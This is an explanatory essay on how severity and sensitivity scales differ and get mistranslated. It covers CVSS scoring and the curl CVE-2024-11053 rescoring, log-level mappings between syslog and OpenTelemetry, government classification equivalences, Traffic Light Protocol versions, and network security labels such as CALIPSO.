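Both sets of words remain in use. DefendEdge's *Vulnerability Summary for the Week of February 2, 2026* (2026) lists a flaw with a score of 10 under "High". The flaw has a 2025 identifier, so the score probably comes from version 3 or 4 and only the heading follows the old scheme. *Security Bulletin 11 February 2026* (2026), from the Singapore government's SingCERT, labels flaws that score 9.0 or higher "critical".

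Version 4, released in November 2023, keeps the cut-points of version 3 but changes what goes into the score. Radical Notion's *CVSS 4.0 vs 3.1* reports that version 4 drops Scope and asks separately about damage to the flawed system and to others, and it warns against comparing the two versions' numbers directly. Version 4 also adds letters to the score's name. CVSS-B means the assessor used only the base metrics, T adds information about current threats, and E adds information about the user's own environment. Version 4 fills in default values for anything the assessor leaves out, so without the letters a receiver couldn't tell a considered answer from a default.

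Since version 3, assessors have also written their answers as a string that begins with the version, as in `CVSS:3.1/AV:N/AC:L` followed by the remaining metrics. The `CVSS:3.1` prefix is a scale identifier. CERT/CC's *CVSS Qualitative Severity Rating Scale* publishes the five severity words and their cut-points as a file with its own namespace and version number. Software can load these definitions directly, unlike the definitions a trustmark links to in *Vectors of Trust*.

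### Severity and an organization's risk

The CVSS base score describes a software flaw, regardless of who runs the software. FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* bases the score on characteristics that stay constant over time and assumes the reasonable worst case across different environments. The score therefore leaves out whether a company has the software, what data is on the affected machine, and whether attackers are using the flaw. Microsoft's content filter grades severity in the same sense.

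With version 2's optional metrics, two organizations can start from the same base score for the same flaw and reach very different final scores. A bank that runs the flawed web server for all its online banking, and has a temporary fix available, might adjust the base score of 9.0 to 8.2. An organization that has the server only in a laboratory would adjust it to 0.

A modest score can also understate the danger. *Cleaning the NVD* cites CVE-2004-0113, a flaw of medium severity under version 2. Attackers were still using it in 2018, 14 years after its disclosure, to install cryptocurrency-mining software on other people's machines.

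CISO2CISO's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), a copy of FIRST's guide, states in a heading that the base score "Measures Severity, not Risk". But many receivers have only the base score, because the public databases contain no information about their networks.

### The curl case

curl is a free tool and library for transferring data over the internet, with more than 20 billion installations. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, explains in *CVSS is dead to us*, a blog post from January 2025, why the project doesn't use CVSS. The calculator has no input for how few users a flaw affects or how unusual the affected platform is, and it tends to produce high scores for anything that uses a network. curl's security team instead discusses each flaw and rates it low, medium, high or critical.

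In December 2024, the curl team published CVE-2024-11053, an entry in the public list of known flaws called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The team rated the flaw low because an attack depended on special circumstances. The entry had no CVSS score, so the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which adds missing scores, gave it a 9.1, or critical. Security websites then reported a critical flaw in curl, whose team had not announced one since 2013.

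A typical scanner checks the version of each program on a machine and raises an alert if a known flaw in that version has a severity score above a threshold. Stenberg writes that some users delete parts of their operating system to silence the alerts, and that others have contracts that require them to deal with each alert within a set number of business days.

On Sunday, December 15, Stenberg asked CISA to lower the score to 5.3. CISA lowered it to 3.4, a low severity score, without explanation. *The CVE-2024-11053 Sunday shenanigans* (Stenberg, 2024), an email sent the next morning, says this took about two and a half hours, but the later blog post says less than 90 minutes. By then the 9.1 score had been public for about four days, and Stenberg expected some websites to keep calling the flaw critical for a long time.

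The original score looks more like a misjudgment than a difference between scales, since CISA arrived at 3.4 when it looked again. But the two scales do differ. Stenberg proposed 5.3, a score he could get from the calculator, and that falls in the medium band, above his own team's rating.

One reader suggested that curl assign a fixed score to each of its severity words, such as 2 for low and 10 for critical. Stenberg replied that a CVSS score has to come with answers to all the metrics, so the project would have to invent answers about the flaw to produce the right number.

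### Why anyone scores centrally

CISA had reasons to step in. Heise online's *Vulnerability assessment* (2025) explains that the agency sees completing entries that lack information as its duty, and that the rules let it do so without consulting the project that issued them. If each software maker graded flaws by its own definitions, a company running hundreds of programs would have to learn hundreds of scales before deciding what to fix first.

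The makers of a program also don't know everything about how people use it. Several readers made this point under Stenberg's post, and others blamed CISA's scoring, not CVSS. A member of FIRST's CVSS group wrote that the group was discussing how to give a library different scores on different platforms. Stenberg doubted that any single score could suit every environment.

A central scorer can also catch mistakes by the people who issue entries. *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulDB as of 02/13/2026* (2026), from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, compares NIST's answers with those of VulDB, an organization that issues CVE entries. Overall agreement was 66.9%. For CVE-2025-15539, they agreed on seven of the eight metrics, but VulDB rated the damage to availability as low and NIST rated it as high. Because of that one difference, the version 3.1 formula gives the flaw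 a score of 5.3 ("medium") from VulDB's answers and 7.5 ("high") from NIST's.

### Whether assessors agree with each other and with themselves

A common scale helps receivers only if people apply it in much the same way. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 people who use CVSS at work. Each scored four flaws from written descriptions, using version 3.1. Nine months later, 59 of them scored two of the same flaws again.

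Participants often disagreed about basic facts of an attack. For a flaw in Google Chrome, about 70% answered that the attack comes over the network and 30% that it is local. Both answers have some logic, because the browser downloads the malicious file from the internet but then runs it on the user's own machine. FIRST's published examples show that the network answer is correct, but about 30% of participants had never read any of the official documents.

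Scope was the worst metric. For each of the five flaws on which the researchers tested it, about 60% of participants thought the damage stayed within the flawed component and 40% thought it spread. The agreement coefficient was below 0.1 each time, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. One participant compared asking ten people about Scope to tossing a coin ten times. Dropping the metric in version 4 therefore looks sensible.

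The follow-up removes differences between people, since it compares each participant with their own earlier answers:

| Flaw | Same severity as before | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code stored on a website | 19 of 32 | 5 | 8 |
| Server reveals its software version | 21 of 32 | 5 | 6 |
| Malformed PDF in Adobe Acrobat | 15 of 27 | 6 | 6 |
| Missing protective setting for cookies | 12 of 27 | 8 | 7 |

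Of the 59 participants, 68% changed the severity of at least one flaw. Of the 51 changes, 24 lowered the severity and 27 raised it. In the refund example, by contrast, the two agents' definitions made the direction of every error predictable. If an assessor's ratings vary in both directions, a better mapping can't correct them, but averaging several independent assessments of the metrics might help.

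Participants' years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference to their accuracy, but those who consulted the official documents while scoring did better. Some worked backwards from the score they wanted, and one admitted forcing a low score by answering that an attacker would need physical access to the machine.

The participants were volunteers, and the researchers deliberately chose common flaws that experts had found hard to score, so assessors may agree more often on other flaws. Two of the flaws each consisted of a missing precaution, which does no damage by itself, and some participants doubted that CVSS should apply to them. Most participants still found CVSS useful, largely because everyone in the industry recognizes it.

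### Four systems rank 600 flaws

Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, compared whole scoring systems instead of individual assessors. They took 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024 and gathered or assigned ratings under four systems:

| System | What it rates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | severity | 0 to 10 |
| Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) | chance that someone exploits the flaw within 30 days | 0 to 1 |
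| Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) | what the organization should do | Track, Track*, Attend or Act |
| Exploitability Index | likelihood of exploitation, by a neural network and the product's history | 0 to 10 |

The Exploitability Index is an academic model, not the Microsoft rating of the same name. SSVC's result depends partly on how important the affected system is to the organization and the public, so the researchers calculated it for low, medium and high importance.

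Only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four systems. When the researchers sorted the scores into levels, the systems agreed no more than chance would predict, with Cohen's kappa between −0.01 and 0.03 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). These values probably exaggerate the conflict, because no one designed the scales to match level by level. The researchers cut them into quarters for comparisons with SSVC and into ten equal bins for the rest, so EPSS agreed with a CVSS score of 7.5 only if it gave a 30-day exploitation chance between 70% and 80%. Rank correlations avoid this problem, and they showed a weak to moderate relationship between CVSS and two of the other systems, EPSS and the Exploitability Index.

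CVSS also left many flaws tied. The top 20 contained 198 flaws because 178 of them had the same score. An agent with time to fix only 20 would need another rule to choose among them.

Thirteen of the 600 flaws were on CISA's list of those that attackers are known to have exploited. CVSS gave 12 of the 13 at least a 7.0, but this is less impressive because it put more than half of all the flaws in its top three bins. EPSS gave nine of the 13 less than a 10% chance of being exploited and had no score for three. Among 1,226 exploited flaws from CISA's full list, fewer than 20% had ever reached a 50% chance before CISA listed them. A low probability isn't wrong merely because the event happens, so testing EPSS properly would also require counting the flaws with similar scores that nobody exploited.

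SSVC ratings depend heavily on the organization. When importance was set to high, all 13 exploited flaws were rated Act, the most urgent level. When it was set to low, eight were rated Attend and five were rated Track, which means the fix can wait for the organization's normal update cycle. A company that forwarded a "Track" rating to a hospital would be passing on a judgment about its own systems.

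Koscinski and colleagues advise against averaging the systems' scores because each system measures something different. They recommend interpreting each score in light of what the affected machine does for the organization.

### Fewer second opinions in 2026

Until April 2026, NIST aimed to analyze every CVE entry and gave each its own severity score, even if the issuer had already supplied one. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first three months of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. NIST added details to almost 42,000 entries in 2025, a record, but still fell behind. NIST (2026) therefore announced on April 15 that it would prioritize flaws that meet certain criteria and would no longer routinely score entries that the issuer had already scored. Users can request a NIST score by email.

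NIST doesn't expect the growth to slow soon and is developing automated systems to help manage it. NIST doesn't say how much of the growth comes from AI tools that search for flaws.

Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) notes that more receivers will now rely on the issuer's score alone. For a flaw like CVE-2025-15539, they could see "medium" without learning that NIST would have rated it "high". The change avoids duplicated work when the issuer is careful, but it also removes a check on careless issuers.

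Software could also misread NIST's new label for entries outside its criteria, "Lowest Priority - not scheduled for immediate enrichment". The priority refers to NIST's own queue, and NIST acknowledges that these flaws may have a significant impact on the systems they affect. An agent that took "lowest priority" as advice about patching would underestimate them.

### Logs in which 0 is the worst level

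A log is a record of what a program does, and each message usually has a severity level so that people can filter out the routine ones. Syslog, a long-established standard for log messages, numbers its levels from 0 for an emergency that makes the system unusable to 7 for debugging details. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting logs from many sources, numbers them from 1 to 24, with higher numbers for more severe events.

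OpenTelemetry's *Logs Data Model* divides its numbers into six ranges of four, called trace, debug, info, warn, error and fatal. Whoever connects a new source has to map each of its levels to a number according to what the level means. OpenTelemetry's *Data Model Appendix* gives example mappings for syslog and for Event Tracing for Windows (ETW), among others:

| OpenTelemetry number | Syslog level | ETW level |
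|---|---|---|
| 21 (fatal) | Emergency, 0 | Critical, 1 |
| 19 (error) | Alert, 1 | |
| 18 (error) | Critical, 2 | |
| 17 (error) | Error, 3 | Error, 2 |
| 13 (warn) | Warning, 4 | Warning, 3 |
| 10 (info) | Notice, 5 | |
| 9 (info) | Informational, 6 | Info, 4 |
| 5 (debug) | Debug, 7 | Verbose, 5 |

If a developer copies syslog's numbers into OpenTelemetry's severity field without applying the mapping, alerts, critical events, errors and warnings arrive as 1 to 4, the trace range, which most systems switch off by default. An emergency arrives as 0, which OpenTelemetry reserves for an unspecified severity. A debugging message arrives as 7, which is also in OpenTelemetry's debug range, so a developer who tested the connection with such a message would conclude that it worked.

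ETW uses 0 in yet another way, as an instruction to record the event whatever the filter settings. This value doesn't indicate how serious the event is, so the appendix maps it to "unspecified".

### Keeping the original level

OpenTelemetry gives each message two severity fields. `SeverityNumber` contains the translated level, which software uses to sort and filter messages. `SeverityText` contains the source's original word for the level. The specification recommends showing people both, for example as "INFO (Informational)".

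The second field lets a receiver replace the sender's translation with its own. The appendix maps syslog's "alert" to 19 (error), but OpenTelemetry's own PHP library maps it to 21 (fatal). The library's comments describe an alert as something that should wake people up, such as an entire website going down. An agent that calls an engineer only at 21 or above would do so for that failure under the library's mapping, but not under the appendix's. If the agent also receives the word "alert", it can apply its own rule.

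Keeping the original severity word also preserves distinctions that are lost in converting to a coarser scale. Zap, a logging library, has only one level in the info range, so syslog's "notice" and "informational" both become "Info" there. Someone converting the messages back can't tell them apart by level, but can do so by the original word if it is still attached.

A receiver sometimes needs to know where a severity word came from, because "Critical" translates to 18 in OpenTelemetry's numbers if it comes from syslog and to 21 if it comes from ETW. For ETW, the appendix keeps the raw level number in a field named `etw.level`, so the field name identifies the scale. ETW also lets software makers define levels 16 to 255 themselves. The mapping turns all of these into "unspecified", but a receiver that knows a maker's definitions can still interpret the raw number.

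Senders can leave these fields out. If the original word is missing, software may display OpenTelemetry's short name instead, and a reader could mistake that name for the source's own word. If both severity fields are missing, OpenTelemetry lets systems treat the message as routine information, whereas the defaults in the Model Context Protocol are cautious.

The central CVE feed apparently dropped curl's own severity rating for CVE-2024-11053. A developer of scanning software commented under *CVSS is dead to us* that curl includes a rating in the data it publishes for each flaw, but that the feed's copy lacked it. The developer called CVSS a terrible measure of severity, but often had no other value that could be extracted reliably. If the feed had included curl's "low" alongside CISA's 9.1, a scanner could at least have shown users that the two ratings disagreed.

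## Government classification markings across borders

Engineers can change a log-level mapping in the next release, but governments write some of their mappings between classification markings into international agreements, because a state that misreads an ally's marking could expose the ally's secrets. Official documents show how governments deal with missing levels, changed scales and markings that mean different things in different offices.

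### What SECRET means to its reader

A marking such as SECRET indicates how much damage disclosure could do. It also determines who may see a document and how they must store, send and destroy it, so a clerk can file a SECRET folder correctly without reading it.

NATO defines its classification levels by how much damage disclosure would do to NATO. Disclosing COSMIC TOP SECRET information would do "exceptionally grave damage", NATO SECRET information grave damage, and NATO CONFIDENTIAL information damage. NATO RESTRICTED is the level below these.

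Britain also considers who might try to get the information. Under the Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications* (2018), SECRET requires both serious harm and a highly capable adversary, such as a foreign state or a sophisticated criminal group. In its *Government Classification Scheme*, the Ministry of Justice tells staff not to use SECRET merely because a file concerns a murder trial or a threat to someone's life. A file that could get a witness killed may therefore be marked only OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE in Britain, though it might be marked higher on a scale based on damage alone.

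Even when two documents have the same marking and the same holder, the handling rules can differ. The UK government's *International Classified Exchanges* (2020) sets rules for British offices that hold other organizations' documents. An office can use an approved commercial courier to send a document marked CONFIDENTIAL by the European Space Agency (ESA), but not one marked CONFIDENTIAL by NATO. In other ways, the rules for the ESA document are stricter. The office must register it, protect it against eavesdropping on signals from electronic equipment, and keep a certificate when it destroys it, none of which is required for the NATO document.

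### The missing RESTRICTED level

The United States dropped its own RESTRICTED level in 1953, so its lowest classified level is CONFIDENTIAL. Britain's rules for partners' documents show how much difference one level can make:

| | Partner's RESTRICTED | Partner's CONFIDENTIAL |
|---|---|---|
| Reader's clearance | none | Security Check, a formal vetting |
| Storage | lockable office furniture | approved security container, or a storage area with extra controls |
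| Contractor's premises | no clearance | facility clearance |
| Destruction | any method that prevents reconstruction | approved equipment, with a cleared witness |

Suppose an ally sends an American workshop a repair manual marked RESTRICTED. If the workshop over-reads the marking and treats the manual as CONFIDENTIAL, its mechanics need security clearances to read something the ally's mechanics might keep in a locked desk. If it under-reads the marking and treats the manual as unclassified, someone could email it unencrypted, and the government might have no legal ground to refuse a member of the public who asks for a copy.

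An older rule in the US Army's *AR 380-5 Chapter XI Foreign Government Information* accepted that some information would be treated as more sensitive than its original marking indicated. If an otherwise unclassified Defense Department document included RESTRICTED information from NATO or a foreign government, its author had to mark the whole document CONFIDENTIAL, a higher level.

Section 2001.54 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), on foreign government information, allows a middle course called "Confidential, Modified Handling". The United States still classifies the material, but agencies may protect it less strictly than U.S. CONFIDENTIAL documents if they give it at least the protection the originating government requires. This in effect creates an extra level for foreign documents without adding one to the U.S. scale.

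Translation in the other direction can also raise the level. A US regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile requires staff within NATO to mark and protect certain unclassified information about nuclear facilities and weapons in the Defense Department's custody as NATO RESTRICTED. If an American author then copied that information from a NATO paper into an unclassified report, the Army's older rule would make the report CONFIDENTIAL. The same information would have gone from unclassified to CONFIDENTIAL because each translation avoided reducing its protection.

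Matching markings by their words would be even worse. In US law, "Restricted Data" means information about atomic weapons and nuclear material, according to the CUI Task Force (2009), a government review of document markings. A program that matched NATO RESTRICTED with Restricted Data would treat some of NATO's least sensitive classified papers as nuclear secrets.

### Britain replaces six levels with three

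On April 2, 2014, Britain replaced its six classification levels (UNCLASSIFIED, PROTECT, RESTRICTED, CONFIDENTIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET) with three: OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET. More than 700,000 civil servants and military personnel began using the new levels, according to the UK government's *Whitehall starts using simpler security classifications*. The government expected about 90% of its business to be OFFICIAL. Staff can mark more sensitive material within OFFICIAL as OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, but this is not a separate level.

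The government said that the old system dated from the days of paper, made computer systems needlessly expensive and led people to over-mark documents. The Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications Core Brief for 3rd Party Suppliers* (2013) also called the old distinctions subjective. For example, information was marked PROTECT if its disclosure would cause people "distress" and RESTRICTED if it would cause "substantial distress", so two careful officials could easily choose different levels.

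The brief warned suppliers that there was "no direct mapping" from the old levels to the new ones. The Ministry of Justice gave its staff these instructions for converting old markings:

| Old marking | New marking |
|---|---|
| UNCLASSIFIED | OFFICIAL |
| PROTECT | OFFICIAL, but OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE for particularly sensitive case records |
| RESTRICTED | usually OFFICIAL, but OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE if access needs strict control |
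| CONFIDENTIAL | usually OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, but SECRET if it clearly concerns national security or protected witnesses |
| SECRET | SECRET |
| TOP SECRET | TOP SECRET |

Nobody can convert a CONFIDENTIAL document to the new scale from its marking alone, because that scale depends on the likely adversary as well as the damage. The ministry tells staff to ask the author or the originating department. It also keeps electronic CONFIDENTIAL records off its standard networks until someone responsible for the information has issued new guidance and the system has a suitable rating.

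### Why a partner's CONFIDENTIAL goes up

Other countries and organizations continued to send Britain documents marked CONFIDENTIAL and RESTRICTED. Statewatch, a civil-liberties group, asked in *UK*, its page about the reform, whether documents at these levels would be "bumped up to SECRET". Under the UK government's 2020 rules, Britain generally treats partners' CONFIDENTIAL documents as SECRET. It handles their RESTRICTED documents as OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, with some additional controls.

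British officials usually give an old British document marked CONFIDENTIAL a lower level than a foreign document with the same marking. They can re-examine their own documents, but they have promised partners a certain level of protection for foreign ones. Giving foreign documents the higher level keeps that promise without anyone having to reassess the contents.

Rounding a marking up to a higher level can also cause problems. Under the 2020 rules, British officials should not ask a partner's staff for SECRET-level clearance to read the partner's own CONFIDENTIAL material.

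OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE was only an approximate match for RESTRICTED, which has some stricter controls. Officials may sometimes send Britain's own OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE information to a partner without encryption, for example if no suitable method is available and the originator accepts the risk. They generally may not do this with a partner's RESTRICTED information, and they may not discuss that information on an unsecured phone line.

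### Old markings after the reform

Britain could not switch every user to its new classification scheme at once. *New Government Security Classification Scheme goes live* (2014), from the defense and aerospace trade body ADS, reported that police forces would start about six months later. The Ministry of Defence kept the old markings on existing contracts until it formally notified each supplier, and it kept CONFIDENTIAL for an interim period. ADS worried that departments would apply the new levels differently, leaving suppliers to meet several standards on the same computer system.

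Britain also had to settle the change with its partners. By launch day it had agreed on letters with the United States and Spain, and NATO's security office had accepted the new arrangements. It was still in talks with France and Germany. Later that year Britain updated its security agreements with Finland, France, Bulgaria and Japan, probably at least partly because of the reform.

Two years after the reform, the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD Form 680 Policy Guidance* (2016) still referred to both scales. It controlled the release to foreign customers of material marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE or above, including material marked RESTRICTED or above before April 2014. A document's date doesn't always show which scale applies. According to ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, sensitive information about gas centrifuges still uses the old RESTRICTED, CONFIDENTIAL and SECRET markings. A British document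 marked SECRET can therefore belong to either scale.

Britain revised the definitions again in 2023 without renaming the levels. Ministry of Justice guidance that refers to the 2018 policy allows OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE for some information whose loss could have "severely damaging consequences". The UK government's *Government Security Classifications Policy Quick Read*, updated in 2024, limits OFFICIAL to information that could cause no more than moderate damage. Under the government's *Guidance 1.7*, staff need to update the classification of historic information only if they redraft or replace it. Two documents marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE may therefore follow different definitions, and the marking doesn't show which.

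### What an equivalence table promises

A General Security Agreement is a binding treaty under which two governments protect each other's classified information. Britain had eight such agreements in 2020. Each side promises to give the other's information "a similar or acceptable level of protection" to what it gives its own at the corresponding level. The agreement doesn't require both sides to define damage the same way or to choose the same level for a given document. Britain also promises to use a partner's information only for the purpose it was provided for, unless the originator agrees otherwise.

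Defense ministries make similar arrangements for military information. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK-Australia Arrangements for the Handling and Transmission of Defence Classified Information* (2024) gives suppliers these equivalents, among others:

| Marking on the document | How the other country's suppliers handle it |
|---|---|
| Australian PROTECTED | as UK OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, with the extra measures for international RESTRICTED information |
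| Australian OFFICIAL: Sensitive | as UK OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE |
| Australian OFFICIAL | as UK OFFICIAL |
| Australian FOR OFFICIAL USE ONLY, an older marking | as UK OFFICIAL |
| UK OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE | as Australian OFFICIAL: Sensitive |

Australia ranks PROTECTED above OFFICIAL: Sensitive, but both correspond to Britain's OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE. If a British supplier replaced PROTECTED with OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE and later returned the document, an Australian supplier would handle it as OFFICIAL: Sensitive, one level below its original marking. Britain's 2020 rules avoid this by forbidding staff to replace a partner's marking with a British one. Keeping the original marking also lets the British supplier see that the document needs the extra measures for PROTECTED material. OpenTelemetry keeps a log message's original severity word for a similar reason.

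In this table, older Australian documents get less protection than newer ones with a similar marking. The notice describes FOR OFFICIAL USE ONLY as a marking for "legacy sensitive information" but protects it only as OFFICIAL, while OFFICIAL: Sensitive gets the higher British marking. The suppliers can apply this rule because the older marking has a different name. If Australia had kept the name and changed the definition, the suppliers would have needed a date or version number to tell which definition applied.

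Britain puts "UK" in front of OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, SECRET and TOP SECRET on documents it sends abroad. The prefix only partly identifies the scale, because it shows the country but not the edition of its rules. The Cabinet Office also tells staff to leave off additional labels unless the partner has agreed to them. One such label is LOCSEN, which marks information that locally hired embassy staff may not see. Other governments don't recognize these labels, and the Cabinet Office expects them to cause confusion.

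### "For Official Use Only" in several agencies

Even agencies of one government can use the same marking differently. US agencies hold much information that is too sensitive to publish freely but doesn't qualify for CONFIDENTIAL, such as business secrets and details of police investigations. They called it "sensitive but unclassified" and developed their own markings for it.

In 2009, the CUI Task Force found over 100 markings and at least 130 sets of labeling or handling rules. Several agencies used "For Official Use Only", but each had its own policy. Someone who received similar documents with that marking from two agencies had to work out which agency's rules applied to each.

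A town's police chief might receive a federal warning marked only "sensitive", with no rules for handling it. The task force reported that officials in this position were often reluctant to pass information to other police or emergency crews who might need it. A chief who reads the marking too strictly could leave an ambulance crew without a warning that the sender would have been willing to share.

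The task force recommended one system for all such information, with common markings, training and oversight. President Obama's executive order of November 2010 established a single system, called Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI). By December 2024, the Defense Department's security agency, DCSA, was publishing training material on the shared markings. According to the material, if a CUI document has no label limiting its distribution, anyone with an authorized, lawful government purpose may have access, but the missing label isn't permission to publish the document.

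The reform was still incomplete in February 2026, when the regulation on unclassified nuclear information, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, had its own rules for identifying, marking and protecting that material. Some special rules will probably remain, because Congress wrote separate protections for some information into law. A common name makes such rules easier to find, but a recipient still has to know which category a document belongs to.

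### The Traffic Light Protocol

Security teams that warn each other about cyberattacks use a simpler set of labels, the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP). Its labels show how far a recipient may share information, rather than how much damage disclosure would do. FIRST, which also maintains CVSS, published version 1.0 in August 2016 and version 2.0 in August 2022. FIRST (2022) defines the current labels as follows:

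| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | only the individual recipients |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | people in the recipient's organization who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | people in the recipient's organization, and its clients, who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | the recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | anyone |

AMBER+STRICT was new in version 2.0, and CLEAR replaced WHITE. "Clients" here means those who receive cybersecurity services from the organization.

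Who may see an AMBER warning depends on who receives it, so forwarding the label unchanged can widen the audience. Suppose a national agency receives an AMBER warning and sends it to a regional government, one of its clients. If the label is still AMBER, the regional government may think it can inform its own clients, such as the towns whose networks it protects. CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) therefore tells the agency to change the label to AMBER+STRICT before forwarding the warning. Under Britain's rule against replacing a partner's marking, the label would stay AMBER and the warning could reach the towns.

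Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) labels don't include a version number. In version 1.0, the short definition of AMBER was "restricted to participants' organizations", but the longer text also allowed sharing with clients who needed the information to protect themselves. In version 2.0, senders who want to exclude clients must use AMBER+STRICT, so plain AMBER on a new report suggests that the sender accepts sharing with clients. Plain AMBER on an older report is weaker evidence of this, because the sender had no stricter AMBER label to choose and may have relied on the short definition.

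The definition of GREEN also changed. Version 1.0 let recipients share with peers in their "sector or community", so a group of hospitals could reasonably have used GREEN for a report meant only for other hospitals. Under version 2.0, recipients assume that "community" means everyone in cybersecurity unless the sender defines it. Someone who applied the current definition to the hospitals' old report could send it to banks and software companies, believing this was allowed.

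Older software can also misread new labels. A program written for version 1.0 might not recognize AMBER+STRICT, and if it treated the label as AMBER, it would allow sharing with clients. CISA began using version 2.0 on November 1, 2022, almost three months after its release, and FIRST wanted everyone to finish the change by January 2023. Senders and receivers could easily have been using different versions in the meantime. FIRST lets designers of automated exchanges decide how to send the labels, so they could add a version field.

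Conventions differ on how to treat information that has no label. CISA tells participants in spoken discussions to assume that unlabeled information is CLEAR, meaning they may share it with anyone. The UK government treats unmarked government information as OFFICIAL by default. If a British official forgot to label their remarks at an international meeting, other participants could assume they were free to publish them.

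## Security labels that name their policy

An official who receives a paper marked SECRET can usually see from the letterhead whose rules apply. A computer on a network receives the same document as small packets, and may have to decide how to handle each one from a few numbers at its start. Engineers who built networks for classified data therefore put an identifier in the label to show whose definitions apply.

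### A number within a domain

*Commercial IP Security Option (CIPSO 2.2)* is a 1992 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Earlier packet labels served only the US Defense Department, and CIPSO was meant for other government and civilian users too. A CIPSO label contains a sensitivity level from 0 to 255 and the number of a domain of interpretation, which is a set of systems that agree on what the values mean. The authority that runs each domain decides what the values mean and sends the domain's computers a table of those meanings. One domain might use 5 for Unclassified while another uses 1. The authority doesn't have to share the table outside the domain, because the table itself may be sensitive.

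The CIPSO draft expired in January 1993, but *Registry Specification for Mandatory Access Control (MAC) Security Label Formats* (Quigley, Lu and Haynes, 2015) describes CIPSO as widely supported in systems that keep data of different classification levels apart.

In *Common Architecture Label IPv6 Security Option (CALIPSO)*, StJohns, Atkinson and Thomas (2009) define a similar label for IPv6, the newer version of the internet protocol. They intend it only for closed networks, such as those run by armed forces or by banks that restrict news of mergers. They write that SECRET "by itself is not meaningful" unless the reader knows whether it comes from, for example, Britain's Ministry of Defence, NATO or a private company.

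A CALIPSO label has a domain, a level and any number of compartments, which are separate subject areas such as finance or research. Software compares two labels by this rule:

A dominates B if both have the same domain, A's level is at least B's, and A's compartments include all of B's

Someone may read data only if their clearance dominates the data's label. Someone cleared for SECRET research therefore can't read a SECRET finance file, because neither label dominates the other. Two labels from different domains are always incomparable, even if both have level 5 and no compartments. If the two refund agents had used labels like these, agent B would have found agent A's "medium" incomparable with its own levels and would not have taken it as permission to pay $40,000.

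### Packets from an unknown domain

A computer that receives a CALIPSO packet first checks that the label arrived undamaged. It then checks that it recognizes the label's domain, that its administrator allows that domain on this connection, and that the level and compartments are within the range set for that domain. If any check fails, the computer discards the packet and should log a security fault.

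The sender receives no notice of this. Under CIPSO, the receiver instead returns an error message identifying the field it didn't recognize, which would help an engineer find a misconfigured machine. But the error message must have the same label as the packet that caused it, and the CIPSO draft says that a computer that can't interpret a label probably can't send anything with that label either. StJohns and colleagues keep most refusals silent for security reasons and accept that this may make faults harder to trace.

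When a packet has no label, the first CALIPSO router to receive it inserts the highest label assigned to the sending machine. If that label is unknown, the router inserts the highest one allowed on the connection. StJohns and colleagues call this the only safe value when the router has no other information. An unlabeled packet from a machine cleared for TOP SECRET work is therefore labeled TOP SECRET, even if its contents aren't sensitive.

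### Relabeling at a boundary

Under CALIPSO, two organizations that want to exchange data between their domains must agree to the exchange and publish a table that maps one domain's values to the other's, much as governments do in treaties. The table doesn't have to cover every label, and the agreement may apply in only one direction.

A gateway between the networks then applies the table. If domain 20 uses level 3 for SECRET and domain 30 uses level 7, the gateway first checks that a packet labeled 20/3 was allowed to arrive on its connection. It then changes the label to 30/7 and checks that the relabeled packet may leave on the other side. If the table has no entry for 20/3, the gateway discards the packet rather than looking for the nearest level.

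The gateway may change only how the label represents the sensitivity, not the sensitivity itself. Normally, an authorized person must examine the information before lowering its level, and products must come with automatic raising and lowering switched off. Britain's practice of treating a partner's CONFIDENTIAL documents as SECRET would probably count as raising, so an administrator would have to enable it.

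Relabeling also conflicts with protection against tampering. A sender can add a cryptographic code that covers the whole packet, including the label, so that the recipient can detect any change. If a gateway translates the label, the code no longer matches the packet, so the gateway has to discard any protected packet that needs relabeling.

### Labels on signed mail

*Enhanced Security Services for S/MIME* (Hoffman, 1999), the standard for labels on signed email, avoids this conflict by leaving the original label in place and allowing translations beside it. S/MIME is a standard for signing and encrypting email. Every S/MIME security label must include a policy identifier, a unique number for the security policy that defines the rest of the label. The label can also include a classification, which is another number, and categories that further restrict who may read the message.

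The classifications 0 to 5 have customary names, from "unmarked" to "top-secret", but no universal rules for using them. Organizations can also define other numbers, and a higher number need not mean a higher classification. The US Defense Message System used 5 for top-secret and 11 for Sensitive But Unclassified, which ranks lower. CALIPSO, by contrast, requires higher numbers to mean higher sensitivity.

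The sender signs the label together with the message, and the recipient's program must verify the signature before using the label. If the program doesn't recognize the policy identifier, it should stop and report an error.

A signer can also attach equivalent labels, which state what the signer believes the original label means under other policies. Each must belong to a different policy and can only translate the original label. So a company that considers a message more sensitive than its sender did has to enclose the whole message in an outer signed layer with its own label.

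### One message from Acme to Widget

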